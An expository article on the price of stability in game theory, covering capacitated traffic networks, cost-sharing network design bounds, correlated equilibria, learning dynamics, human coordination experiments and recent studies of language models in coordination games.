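Researchers compared the best equilibrium with the optimum years before the ratio was called the "price of stability." Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish versus Coordinated Routing in Network Games*, lists three examples from 1994 and 1995, several years before Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou argued for using the worst equilibrium. Schulz and Stier-Moses (2002), in *On the performance of user equilibrium in traffic networks*, returned to the best equilibrium when they studied roads with limited capacity. Some of Anshelevich's group had called the ratio the "optimistic price of anarchy" before the group introduced the current term in 2004.

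### Roads with limited capacity

If roads have no capacity limits, all equilibria of a road network with very many drivers have the same total travel time, so it makes no difference which one a planner proposes. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2003) shows how much this changes when roads can fill up. In that case, a traffic pattern is an equilibrium if no driver has a quicker route with spare capacity on every road.

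Their example resembles the network of Braess's paradox, where a link that takes no time lets drivers combine the variable roads of two ordinary routes. Suppose each variable road has room for only half the drivers, and there is also a direct road that always takes 10 hours.

In one equilibrium, which is also the optimum, half of the drivers take each ordinary route and everyone travels for 1.5 hours. Combining the two variable roads would take only an hour, but no driver can switch to that route because the other variable road is full. In another equilibrium, half of the drivers combine the variable roads and fill both of them. Each ordinary route includes one of the full roads, so the other drivers have to take the direct road. The average trip is (1 + 10) ÷ 2 = 5.5 hours, and it grows without limit as the direct road gets slower. The price of anarchy is therefore infinite for this class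 of networks, even with affine delays.

The price of stability is still at most 4/3. Correa and colleagues consider the traffic pattern that minimises the potential function (the sum of the areas under the delay curves) among all patterns that respect the capacities. They show that this pattern is an equilibrium and that, if travel times were fixed at their values in it, no other feasible pattern would have a lower total travel time. The proof of the 4/3 bound starts from this inequality, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The bad equilibrium violates the inequality because, with travel times fixed at their values there, the good pattern would average 1.5 hours instead of 5.5.

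The potential minimiser is within a factor of 4/3 of the optimum, so the best equilibrium is too, though the two aren't always the same. The potential minimiser is also easy to compute, which matters to anyone who wants to recommend it. Correa and colleagues note that traffic engineers have used equilibria to predict what drivers do and have also suggested that route-guidance systems should *prescribe* equilibria.

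### Sharing the cost of a network

Anshelevich and colleagues developed the idea using a game in which *k* players build a network together. Each player needs a path between two points, and each edge has a fixed cost that the players who use it split equally. The social cost is the total cost of all edges in use.

Suppose *k* players all want to get from the same start to the same destination by one of two parallel edges, one costing 1 and the other *k*, and the players on an edge split its cost equally. If everyone uses the expensive edge, each player pays *k*/*k* = 1. A player who switched to the cheap edge would have it alone and also pay 1, so nobody gains by switching. The total cost is *k* and the optimum is 1, so the price of anarchy is *k*.

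This equilibrium doesn't depend on a tie. Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi (2016), in *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games*, give the cheap edge a cost slightly above 1, so a player who switches to it alone pays more. No equilibrium of a cost-sharing game costs more than *k* times the optimum. Each player could switch to their path in the optimal network and would pay at most the whole cost of that network, even if no one else shared the cost. So no player pays more than that at equilibrium, and together they pay at most *k* times as much.

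A designer does far better by proposing the cheap edge. Each player then pays 1/*k*, no player gains by switching, and the price of stability of this game is 1.

### Why some equilibrium is always within a factor of $H_k$

In other networks even the best equilibrium costs more than the optimum, but Anshelevich and colleagues proved that it never costs more than $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ times as much. They used a potential function that Rosenthal had introduced in 1973 to show that congestion games have pure equilibria. If $c_e$ is the cost of edge *e* and $x_e$ is the number of players on it under profile *S*, the potential is

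$$\Phi(S) = \sum_{e \text{ in use}} c_e \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{x_e}\right).$$

A player who joins an edge that already has *x* users pays $c_e/(x+1)$ for it, and the potential rises by the same amount because the sum in brackets gains one term. When a player leaves an edge, the sum loses its last term, and the potential falls by what the player was paying. The change in the potential therefore equals the change in the mover's own cost, although the move also changes what others pay.

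The sum in brackets is at least 1 and at most $H_k$, so for every profile

$$\text{cost}(S) \le \Phi(S) \le H_k \cdot \text{cost}(S).$$

Now start with the players at the optimum *O* and let them take turns switching to cheaper paths. Every switch lowers the potential, so no profile can recur. Since there are finitely many profiles, the switching ends at some profile *N* where nobody can gain, which is an equilibrium. It satisfies

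$$\text{cost}(N) \le \Phi(N) \le \Phi(O) \le H_k \cdot \text{cost}(O).$$

The harmonic sum grows slowly, from about 2.9 for ten players to 5.2 for a hundred and 14.4 for a million, while the price of anarchy can be as high as the number of players.

The proof is also useful to a designer who can't find the best equilibrium, which is computationally hard. If the designer can start the players at the optimum, they can switch strategies as they like and will still end up within a factor of $H_k$ of the optimum. This may take many switches, since Anshelevich and colleagues found games in which the number grows exponentially with *k*.

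### Four players who leave one by one

For directed networks, where each edge can carry traffic only one way, no smaller bound is possible. Take four players who start at the same point and have different destinations. They can share a path that costs 1.01, or each can use a path of their own, which costs 1 for Player 1, 1/2 for Player 2, 1/3 for Player 3 and 1/4 for Player 4. The optimum is for all four to share, at a total cost of 1.01. If a designer proposes this, they leave one after another:

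| Players on the shared path | Each pays | Next to leave | Cost of that player's own path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2525 | Player 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.3367 | Player 3 | 0.3333 |
| 2 | 0.505 | Player 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.01 | Player 1 | 1 |

They end up paying $H_4$ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 2.08 in total. As the cost of the shared path falls towards 1, the ratio of this total to the optimum approaches $H_4$. With *k* players and own paths that cost 1, 1/2, ..., 1/*k*, the ratio approaches $H_k$.

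Player 4 would pay at least 0.2525 on the shared path however many others used it, so Player 4 is always better off alone. That leaves at most three players to share the path, and the same reasoning applies to Player 3, then Player 2, then Player 1. The game therefore has only one equilibrium, so there is no better one to propose, and its price of anarchy and price of stability are equal.

The result also depends on how the players divide the costs, which is partly up to the protocol designer. In an earlier model, some of the same researchers let users offer any share of any edge's cost. Some networks then had no pure equilibrium, and in others some users paid little or nothing. Equal shares guarantee a pure equilibrium within a factor of $H_k$ of the optimal cost. This guarantee fails if users pay in proportion to their traffic, though that rule may seem just as fair. The potential function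 no longer works, and Anshelevich and colleagues give an example in which the price of stability grows in proportion to *k*.

### Undirected networks

The four-player example fails if players can use edges in both directions. Suppose the shared path leads to a hub, and free edges connect the hub to each player's destination. All four players can then take Player 4's own path, which costs 0.25, and the other three can continue along the free edges through the hub to their own destinations. Each player's share of the cost is 0.0625, and this outcome is both the optimum and an equilibrium.

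The bound of $H_k$ still applies to undirected networks, but it is not tight. For two players, $H_2$ is 1.5, but *On the price of stability for undirected network design* (Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues, 2009) showed that the price of stability is exactly 4/3. For three players, $H_3$ is about 1.83, and *Improving the H_k-Bound on the Price of Stability* (Disser, Feldmann and colleagues, 2012) put the true value between 1.571 and 1.634. The same paper gave the first proof that the value is below $H_k$ for every number of players, though the margin shrinks very quickly as *k* grows. *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani, 2014) improved the bound to roughly $H_{k/2}$ for large *k*, which is about 0.69 lower than $H_k$.

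That bound still grows without limit, but the worst example known when these papers were written, a complicated construction by Bilò and colleagues, has a price of stability of only about 2.245. Tighter bounds are known when all players have the same destination. Li (2008) proved one that grows slightly more slowly than $H_k$ in *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*. For networks that also have a player at every node, Lee and Ligett reduced the bound to order log log log *k* in *Improved Bounds on the Price of Stability in Network Cost Sharing Games*, and Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli reduced it to a constant in 2013. Freeman and colleagues extended the constant bound to networks in which some nodes have no player, provided that no edge joins two such nodes.

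| Type of network | Highest known price of stability | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | $H_k$ | $H_k$ |
| Undirected | 2.245 | about $H_{k/2}$ for large *k* (2014) |
| Undirected, one destination | 1.862 | order log *k* / log log *k* (2008) |
| Undirected, one destination, a player at every node | 1.818 | a large constant (2013) |
| Undirected, three players | 1.571 | 1.634 |
| Undirected, two players | 4/3 | 4/3 |

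These figures are as of 2016, when Freeman and colleagues called the single-destination case one of the most compelling open questions about network games.

The constant bounds needed a new method. Kawase and Makino had shown that the potential argument alone can't give a constant, even with a player at every node. That argument lets players leave the optimum in any order, so its bound must hold for bad orders too. The newer proofs specify the order in which players move. Whenever a player adds an edge that is not in the optimal network, nearby players switch to that player's path and abandon any extra edges they had added. The remaining extra edges are then far apart, and their cost is at most the cost of the optimal network between them.

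### Delays instead of shared costs

Additional players on an edge make it cheaper in a cost-sharing game but slower in road traffic, where the best equilibrium is closer to the optimum. For affine delays and a finite number of drivers, the price of stability is $1 + 1/\sqrt3$, or about 1.577, and the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 5/2.

The potential function for these games adds up, for each road, the delay with one driver, with two drivers and so on up to the actual number. If the delay with *x* drivers is $a_e x + b_e$, a road with *x* drivers contributes $a_e x(x+1)/2 + b_e x$. This is at least half the total delay on the road and at most all of it, so the argument for shared costs gives a bound of 2.

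To get from 2 to 1.577, one also has to use the fact that the potential minimiser is an equilibrium. Let *N* be the minimiser and *O* the optimum, with $n_e$ and $o_e$ drivers on road *e*, and let *C* be the total delay. Two inequalities hold:

1. Φ(*N*) ≤ Φ(*O*), because *N* minimises the potential.
2. *C*(*N*) ≤ *D*, where $D = \sum_e o_e\,(a_e(n_e+1) + b_e)$. No driver gains by switching alone to their route in *O*, and a driver who did so would meet at most $n_e + 1$ drivers on each road, including themselves.

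Adding the slack in both inequalities to *C*(*N*) can only increase it, so

$$C(N) \le C(N) + \big(\Phi(O) - \Phi(N)\big) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\big(D - C(N)\big).$$

It remains to show that the right-hand side is at most $(1 + 1/\sqrt3)\,C(O)$, which one can do road by road. For the part of the delay that depends on traffic, this requires

$$n^2 + \tfrac12\,(o^2 + o - n^2 - n) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,\big(o(n+1) - n^2\big) \le \Big(1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\Big)\, o^2$$

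for all whole numbers *n* and *o*. The two sides are equal when *o* = 1 and *n* is 0 or 1, and the inequality holds for all other values as well. It can fail for fractions, so the proof relies on drivers being indivisible. For the fixed part of the delay, the left-hand side is $o + (o-n)/\sqrt3$, which is clearly at most $(1 + 1/\sqrt3)\,o$.

Caragiannis and colleagues proved this bound in 2006. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias had already found games in 2005 whose best equilibria come arbitrarily close to it, so 1.577 is the exact value.

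### Games in which every equilibrium is bad

In some classes of games, choosing among equilibria hardly helps. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (2025) studies players who can either buy a good or use one that a neighbour has bought. In one example, the network is a tree in which each buyer can share with the two players directly below. The player at the top has to buy the good because nobody can share with them. The two players on the second level then get it for free and don't buy, so the four on the third level have to buy their own. The equilibrium therefore has five buyers. Three would be enough if the second level bought as well, but those two players would be paying only for the benefit of others.

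With five levels, the only equilibrium has 21 buyers and the optimum has 11. As the number of levels grows, the ratio of the two approaches 2. If each buyer can share with *m* players below, the ratio approaches *m*. The paper conjectures that *m* is also the upper limit for all networks that have a pure equilibrium, and proves this for *m* = 1.

*Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (Almagor, Alur and Bansal, 2018) gives a more extreme example. Two players move simultaneously through a series of states and incur costs until they reach a target. In the first state, each says yes or no. If both say yes, they move to a state where each picks 0 or 1, and whether the picks match determines which player incurs a cost of 1. If either says no, both incur a large cost *W* and move to a state that they can leave only if both agree to. Each round without agreement adds another *W* to each player's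 cost.

The optimal total cost is 1, but no pure equilibrium reaches it, because the player who bears that cost could always avoid it by changing their pick. In the best pure equilibrium, both players say no and then leave at once, for a total cost of 2*W*. Since *W* can have many digits, the price of stability can be exponential in the length of the game's description. The price of anarchy is infinite, because the players can also refuse to leave for any number of rounds, and neither can end the game alone.

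Almagor and colleagues consider only pure strategies, and their result depends on that restriction. If both players say yes and each tosses a coin to pick 0 or 1, each has an expected cost of 1/2 and neither can lower it by picking differently. Saying no would cost at least *W*. The optimum is therefore a mixed equilibrium, and the price of stability falls from 2*W* to 1.

### Impossibility results and guarantees

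An impossibility result is strongest when it concerns the best equilibrium, because it shows that proposing a different equilibrium to the players can't help. For a guarantee, the strongest result is about the worst equilibrium, since a welfare bound that holds there holds at every equilibrium.

By this standard, the price of anarchy of *k* in cost-sharing games is a weak negative result, because a designer can avoid it by proposing the cheap edge. The example with four players is a strong negative result, because its only equilibrium costs twice the optimum. For guarantees, a bound on the price of anarchy is stronger than the same bound on the price of stability. With affine delays, the bound of 5/2 holds at whichever equilibrium the drivers reach, while the bound of 1.577 is guaranteed only at the best one.

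Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017) chose their measures on this principle. Their paper, *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, studies automated agents, such as vehicles or network controllers, that pursue a common goal. When a communication failure hides one agent's action from another, the second agent has to estimate its own payoff, for example by taking the average or the maximum over everything the hidden agent might do. The paper compares the outcomes that the agents can reach before and after the failure, so its ratios relate two games rather than an equilibrium and an optimum.

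For negative results, the paper divides the *best* outcome after the failure by the *worst* outcome before it. This comparison favours the agents, yet the ratio can still be close to zero, even if all agents have the same payoffs and the hidden agent can change them by only a tiny amount ε. No reasonable way of estimating the missing payoff prevents this. For positive results, the paper divides the *worst* outcome after the failure by the *best* one before it. This ratio is at least 1 − ε if *all* the other agents lose sight of the hidden agent and assume that it does what is best for them, so losing more information can do less harm. Both ratios use the outcomes in which a common learning rule spends nearly all its time when the agents rarely make mistakes.

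### When nobody can make a proposal

The argument for the best equilibrium assumes that somebody can address all the players and that they will listen. Otherwise, a low price of stability does little to help users who have all settled on the expensive edge and cannot organise a move.

Sometimes the players can reach the better equilibrium themselves. If all *k* of them can agree to switch to the cheap edge, each one's cost falls from 1 to 1/*k*, so the expensive edge is no longer stable. Freeman and colleagues cite results on undirected networks for equilibria that no group of players can improve on by moving together. The cost of even the worst of these exceeds the optimum by a factor that grows only in proportion to log *k*. So if groups can negotiate, they may avoid the factor of *k* without a designer.

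A designer with some authority might also do better than the best equilibrium if players will accept a small loss. Stier-Moses expects few drivers to accept the long detours that the optimum can require, but some may accept a short one. He therefore proposes route guidance that minimises total travel time while limiting how much longer than normal any recommended route can be. On several real road networks, the resulting traffic patterns had a notably lower total travel time than the equilibrium and were about as fair.

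### What a mediator can add

Even if every player refuses to accept any loss, a designer who can send private messages may be able to beat the best Nash equilibrium. The following version of Chicken, with payoffs instead of costs, shows how:

| | Stop | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Cross** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The highest total payoff is 12, when both drivers stop, but each would then prefer to cross. The two pure equilibria, in which one driver stops and the other crosses, have a total payoff of 9. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 2/3. Stopping then earns 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and crossing earns 7 × 2/3 = 14/3. The total is 28/3, or about 9.33, so the mixed equilibrium is the best of the three, although the drivers crash one time in nine.

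A mediator can prevent the crashes. Suppose the mediator tells both drivers to stop half of the time, tells only the first to cross a quarter of the time, and tells only the second to cross the remaining quarter. Each driver hears only their own instruction. A driver who is told to cross knows that the other will stop, and is happy to get 7 instead of 6. A driver who is told to stop knows only that the other will also stop with probability

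$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/4} = \frac23 .$$

These are the same odds as in the mixed equilibrium, so stopping and crossing both earn 14/3, and the driver has no reason to disobey. The instructions therefore form a correlated equilibrium, with an expected total of 12 × 1/2 + 9 × 1/2 = 10.5.

No correlated equilibrium does better. Let *p* be the probability that both drivers are told to stop. A driver who disobeys an instruction to stop gains 1 if the other stops and loses 2 if the other crosses. To keep the first driver obedient, the mediator must tell only the second to cross with probability at least *p*/2. The same applies with the roles reversed. These three probabilities add up to at least 2*p*, so *p* is at most 1/2. The total payoff in every other outcome is at most 9, so the expected total is at most 9 + 3*p*, which is at most 10.5.

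Compared with the best Nash equilibrium, mediation raises welfare by a factor of 10.5 ÷ (28/3) = 1.125. The price of stability is 12 ÷ (28/3) ≈ 1.29 with Nash equilibria and 12 ÷ 10.5 ≈ 1.14 with correlated ones. The improvement depends on the mediator giving each driver their instruction privately. If both instructions were public, a driver who knew the other was going to stop would cross. With public announcements, the mediator can only switch between Nash equilibria, so the average total can't exceed 28/3.

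The case for the best equilibrium thus supports a different benchmark when the designer can send private, random recommendations. Such a designer can achieve the best *correlated* equilibrium, so the usual price of stability can overstate the loss, though it doesn't always. In the cost-sharing game with four players, Player 4 is better off alone whatever the others do, and the same then holds for Players 3, 2 and 1 in turn. No private message can change that, so even a mediator can't reduce the total cost below 2.08.

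## The case for judging a game by the equilibrium that play reaches

Most groups have no designer to propose the best equilibrium and no mediator to send private instructions. Their members make initial choices, react to one another and often reach a point where they stop changing what they do. A third approach judges a game by where that process ends, because an equilibrium that play never reaches doesn't affect anyone's welfare.

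Suppose play in the three-action game with equilibria at (A,A) and (B,B) starts at one of the nine pure profiles, all equally likely. At each step, one randomly chosen player switches to the best reply to the other's current action. The best reply to A or C is A, and the best reply to B is B. If neither player starts with B, they always end up at (A,A). If exactly one does, the first mover determines the outcome, so the two equilibria are equally likely. If both do, they stay at (B,B). Overall, the players reach (A,A) with probability 2/3, and their expected total is 8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 6. The optimum is 10, so the ratio of the optimum to the expected total is 1.67, compared with a price of stability of 1.25 and a price of anarchy for pure equilibria of 5.

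Unlike the other measures, the figure of 1.67 depends on assumptions about where play starts and how players react.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

In 1988 the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published a book on how to predict which of several equilibria players will choose. Two of their criteria conflict in the stag hunt, a game in which it takes two hunters to catch a stag but only one to catch a hare:

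| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| **Hare** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

(Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both equilibria, with total payoffs of 10 and 4. Since 10 is also the highest possible total, the price of stability is 1 and the price of anarchy is 2.5.

(Stag, Stag) is payoff-dominant, which means that both players earn more there than at the other equilibrium. (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant. A player who deviates alone loses 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 2 at (Hare, Hare). Harsanyi and Selten multiply the two players' losses at each equilibrium, which gives 1 and 4, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, it is also the equilibrium whose strategy earns more on average when the other player is equally likely to choose either strategy. Here, Stag earns 2.5 on average and Hare earns 3. Stag is the better choice only if the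 other hunter chooses it with a probability above 2/3.

Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and relied on risk dominance instead. Two results from 1993 also support risk dominance. Kandori, Mailath and Rob studied a population whose members usually choose the best reply to what the others did last but occasionally make a mistake. If everyone hunts stag, more than a third of them must err at once before hunting hare becomes the better choice, while the reverse change takes more than two-thirds. When mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Carlsson and van Damme showed that risk dominance also prevails when each player observes the payoffs with a small private error.

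### The cost of a potential minimiser

In a game with a potential function, one can calculate how often imperfect players visit each profile. Suppose one randomly chosen player at a time reconsiders and picks each strategy with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where *u* is the payoff it would earn and β measures how reliably players choose what is best for them. In the long run, the probability of finding the players at profile *S* is proportional to

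$$e^{\beta\,\Phi(S)},$$

where Φ is the potential. As β grows, they spend nearly all their time where the potential is highest. When payoffs are costs, the sign changes and they favour the profile with the lowest potential.

The stag hunt has a potential of 1 at (Stag, Stag), 2 at (Hare, Hare) and 0 at the other two profiles. With β = 1, the players spend 61 per cent of their time at (Hare, Hare) and 22 per cent at (Stag, Stag). With β = 3, the figures are 95 and 5 per cent.

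This suggests dividing the cost of a potential minimiser by the optimal cost. Asadpour and Saberi called this ratio the inefficiency ratio of stable equilibria, and Kawase and Makino called it the potential-optimal price of anarchy. For games with several minimisers, Kawase and Makino also defined a potential-optimal price of stability, which uses the minimiser with the lowest cost. Disser and colleagues point out that both ratios lie between the price of stability and the price of anarchy, because every potential minimiser is an equilibrium.

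The equilibrium that minimises the potential can be the worst or the best one. In the stag hunt, the ratio of optimal welfare to welfare at this equilibrium is 2.5, the same as the price of anarchy. In the cost-sharing game where ten players choose between an edge that costs 1 and an edge that costs 10, the potential is 2.93 if everyone takes the first edge and 29.3 if everyone takes the second. The minimiser is therefore the optimum, and the ratio is 1, the same as the price of stability. Disser and colleagues found a three-player network where the optimum is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1, but the potential minimiser costs 1.634 times as much. Players who occasionally make mistakes would drift away from the optimum in that network even if a designer started them there.

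The measure gives a more favourable result for drivers on roads with affine delays. Some equilibrium has a total delay at most 1.577 times the optimum, and the proof establishes this for a minimiser of the potential. The bound therefore holds at the equilibrium where such players spend most of their time, not only at one that somebody has to propose.

### Welfare averaged over starting points

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, assume that players begin with random habits and adjust them gradually. If a player uses a strategy with probability *p*, that probability changes at the rate

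$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p\,(u - \bar u),$$

where *u* is the strategy's expected payoff and $\bar u$ is the player's current average. Strategies that do better than average therefore become more common. This rule is called the replicator dynamic. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which play converges to it. Panageas and Piliouras weight the welfare of each equilibrium by the size of its basin and divide the optimum by the weighted average to get the "average price of anarchy".

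They proved that replicator play settles at some profile from every starting point in congestion games with affine delays and in networks of two-player coordination games. Unstable equilibria get no weight in the average price of anarchy, because play from a random start reaches them with probability zero. This excludes some of the equilibria that make the price of anarchy high, such as the one in which *m* jobs pick at random among *m* identical machines. In that game, the average price of anarchy for the load on the busiest machine is exactly 1.

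In the stag hunt, one can work out the basins exactly. Let *p* and *q* be the probabilities with which the two hunters choose Stag. As they adjust, the ratio of $p^2(1-p)$ to $q^2(1-q)$ stays constant. At the mixed equilibrium *p* and *q* are both 2/3, so the ratio is 1, and it must also be 1 along any path that leads there. One solution is *p* = *q*. The other is the curve

$$q = \tfrac12\left(1 - p + \sqrt{1 + 2p - 3p^2}\right),$$

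which separates the two basins. If one hunter starts at *p* = 0.5, the pair ends up hunting stag only if the other starts above 0.81. If one starts at 0.9, the other needs only 0.35. The area under the curve is 0.736, so 73.6 per cent of starting points lead to (Hare, Hare) and 26.4 per cent to (Stag, Stag). The expected total is 5.58, and the average price of anarchy is 10 ÷ 5.58 = 1.79.

Panageas and Piliouras found lower ratios for games in which two players earn *w* each if they match on one action, 1 each if they match on the other, and nothing if they don't match. The price of anarchy grows without limit as *w* increases, but the average price of anarchy is at most about 1.21 for every *w*. For *w* = 4, which is the three-action game without C, their formulas give bounds of 1.06 and 1.18 on the average. The average price of anarchy is at most 1.42 if one central player plays such a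 game with any number of neighbours at once.

These low values depend on the better equilibrium having the larger basin. Suppose we subtract 4 from a player's payoff in the stag hunt whenever the *other* player hunts stag. The deduction doesn't depend on the player's own choice, so incentives don't change and play follows the same paths. But each player now gets 1 at (Stag, Stag) and 2 at (Hare, Hare), so (Hare, Hare), which has the larger basin, is now the better equilibrium. The average price of anarchy falls from 1.79 to 1.15. A theory of how players respond to incentives may predict which equilibrium they reach, but whether that equilibrium is the better one also depends on how each player's choice affects the other's payoff.

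### Play that never settles

In a game with no pure equilibrium, players who keep switching to their best replies never stop switching. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta introduced a measure for this case in 2005. They assume that players use pure strategies and that one player at a time, chosen at random, moves to a best reply. Play eventually enters a set of profiles that it can't leave and within which it can get from any profile to any other. They call this set a sink equilibrium. It may be a single profile, which is then a pure Nash equilibrium, or a cycle, whose welfare is the long-run average over play. The "price of sinking" is the optimal welfare divided by the welfare of the worst sink equilibrium.

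Cycling can produce higher welfare than every Nash equilibrium. Suppose two players each name a number from 1 to 3. The first player wins 1 if the numbers match. The second wins 1 by naming the number that comes after the first player's, with 1 coming after 3. Otherwise nobody wins. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each number with equal probability, and their combined winnings average 2/3. But if they take turns moving to best replies, the second player moves to the next number and the first then matches it, so one of them wins after every move. The price of stability and the price of anarchy are both 1.5, while the price of sinking is 1.

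Cycling can also be much worse, even in valid utility games, where every Nash equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare. Goemans and colleagues found such a game with *n* players in which the price of anarchy is close to 1 but best-reply play ends up with only 1/*n* of the optimal welfare. They proved that the price of sinking in these games never exceeds *n* + 1. A good price of anarchy therefore does not ensure high welfare if players only react to the current profile, though no-regret learning has stronger guarantees.

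### What people do in the laboratory

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil published the best-known experiment on equilibrium selection in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 people played ten rounds of a minimum-effort game without communicating. In each round, everyone chose a number from 1 to 7 and then learned the lowest number in the group. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chooses the same number, nobody gains by changing theirs alone, so the game has seven pure equilibria, one for each number. Each person earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and $0.70 if all choose 1. The price of stability is 1, and the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 1.86.

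In the first round, 33 of the 107 participants chose 7 and two chose 1. From the fourth round on, the lowest number was 1 in every group, and by the tenth round 77 were choosing 1. When fixed pairs played the same game, 12 of 14 reached 7.

The payoffs help to explain the difference. Going from 6 to 7 costs 10 cents and earns an extra 20 cents only if everyone else chooses 7, so it pays only if the chance of that is above one half. In a pair, each player has to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other will choose 7. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 has to choose 7 with a probability above 95 per cent. The potential function, which is 20 cents times the lowest number minus 10 cents times the sum of all the numbers, leads to the same prediction for large groups. In a group of 15, it falls by $1.30 each time everyone moves up by one, so it is highest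 when everyone chooses 1. In a pair, it is the same at all seven equilibria, so it doesn't predict which one the players will reach. A player in a fixed pair could also choose 7 for a few rounds to encourage the other to follow.

Researchers later found several ways to help groups reach better equilibria. The clearest numbers on communication come from a stag hunt that Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross studied in 1992. The safe choice always earned 800 points. The risky one earned 1,000 points if both players chose it and nothing otherwise, so it had the higher expected score only if the other player was more than 80 per cent likely to choose it too. In the last rounds, no pair without communication reached the better equilibrium, and 97 per cent reached the worse one. When one player could make a non-binding announcement of an intended choice, 53 per cent of pairs reached the better equilibrium,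 and when both could, 91 per cent did. Blume and Ortmann later found that messages before each round also led players to choose higher effort in nine-player minimum-effort games.

Growing a group gradually can also help it coordinate on a better equilibrium. Weber (2006) started minimum-effort groups with two players and added more until there were 12. Some of these groups still chose high numbers at full size, while groups that began with 12 players did not. This worked only when the newcomers knew the group's history.

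Brandts and Cooper (2006) took groups of four that had fallen to low effort and raised the bonus that everyone received for each unit of the group's lowest effort. Effort rose. A large increase worked no better than a small one, and cutting the bonus later had little effect. A temporary subsidy may therefore be enough to move a group out of a bad equilibrium, even though the good and bad equilibria both exist before and after it.

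### What language models do

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with more than 20 language models, using 28 multiple-choice questions for which they had answers from people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The goal was to choose the same answer as an unseen partner. The main comparison covered three Llama 3 models with 70 billion parameters, Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion, and two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss. On the Amsterdam questions, these models matched one another about as often as people did. On the Nottingham questions, people did clearly better, partly because they recognised culturally familiar options while the models favoured central ones. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often produced a long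 argument and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list.

All matching answers to these questions are equally good, so the experiment measures whether players reach an equilibrium at all. The same is true of a bargaining game that Aharon and colleagues also used, in which two players decide separately who gets each of several disks. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both receive a penalty. Every pure equilibrium divides the full value, so any loss of welfare comes from disagreement. Playing against recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B earned 28.5 on average and the human side earned 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also earned 28.5, but the human side earned only 18.8.

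*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 models with 301 people on 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. When matching earned a reward, two copies of the same model gave the same answer 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for two people. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85 per cent, Claude 4 Sonnet 79 per cent and GPT-4o 74 per cent. Without the reward, copies still matched 58 per cent of the time and people 14 per cent. Much of the models' success therefore comes from similarity rather than strategy.

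That similarity is a handicap when players are rewarded for giving *different* answers. Copies of a model still matched 27 per cent of the time, while people matched only 4 per cent. A player who chooses at random among *n* answers avoids a match with probability (*n* − 1)/*n* whatever the other player does, so no equilibrium can give either player less than that. This minimum is 96 per cent for the letters of the alphabet and 92 per cent for the months, the topic with the fewest answers. The models' average success rate of 73 per cent is therefore lower than at the *worst* equilibrium. Gemma 3 27B did worst, matching its copy 93 per cent of the time. Telling the models to list many answers and choose one at random improved their results.

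Language models have done well in games where some equilibria are better than others. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play a minimum-effort game with ten players and efforts from 0 to 10. Each player's payoff was twice the lowest effort minus their own effort. Each player earns 10 at the best equilibrium and 0 at the worst, so the price of anarchy is infinite. The models played close to the best equilibrium in 64 per cent of cases. Kumar and colleagues cite human experiments in which average effort fell to about 3 or 4 within five to ten rounds.

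The comparison somewhat favors the models, because their standard instructions stated that everyone would do best if all players chose 10. This is close to the public proposal that the argument for the price of stability assumes. A second version of the instructions omitted the statement, and Kumar and colleagues found that the wording had no effect across their six games as a whole. This suggests that the hint wasn't decisive, but the pooled result doesn't establish that for this game in particular.

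*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied stag hunts among copies of seven models, including GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. In the main version, Stag paid 4 if at least three of five players chose it and 0 otherwise, while Hare always paid 2. The players moved in turn and could see earlier choices, which makes coordination easier than in most human experiments. A program secretly reversed some players' choices. With one player reversed, the group succeeded 97 per cent of the time. With four reversed, it succeeded only 12 per cent of the time, but the players' original choices would have succeeded in 78 per cent of cases, so the models were mostly still trying to reach the better equilibrium.

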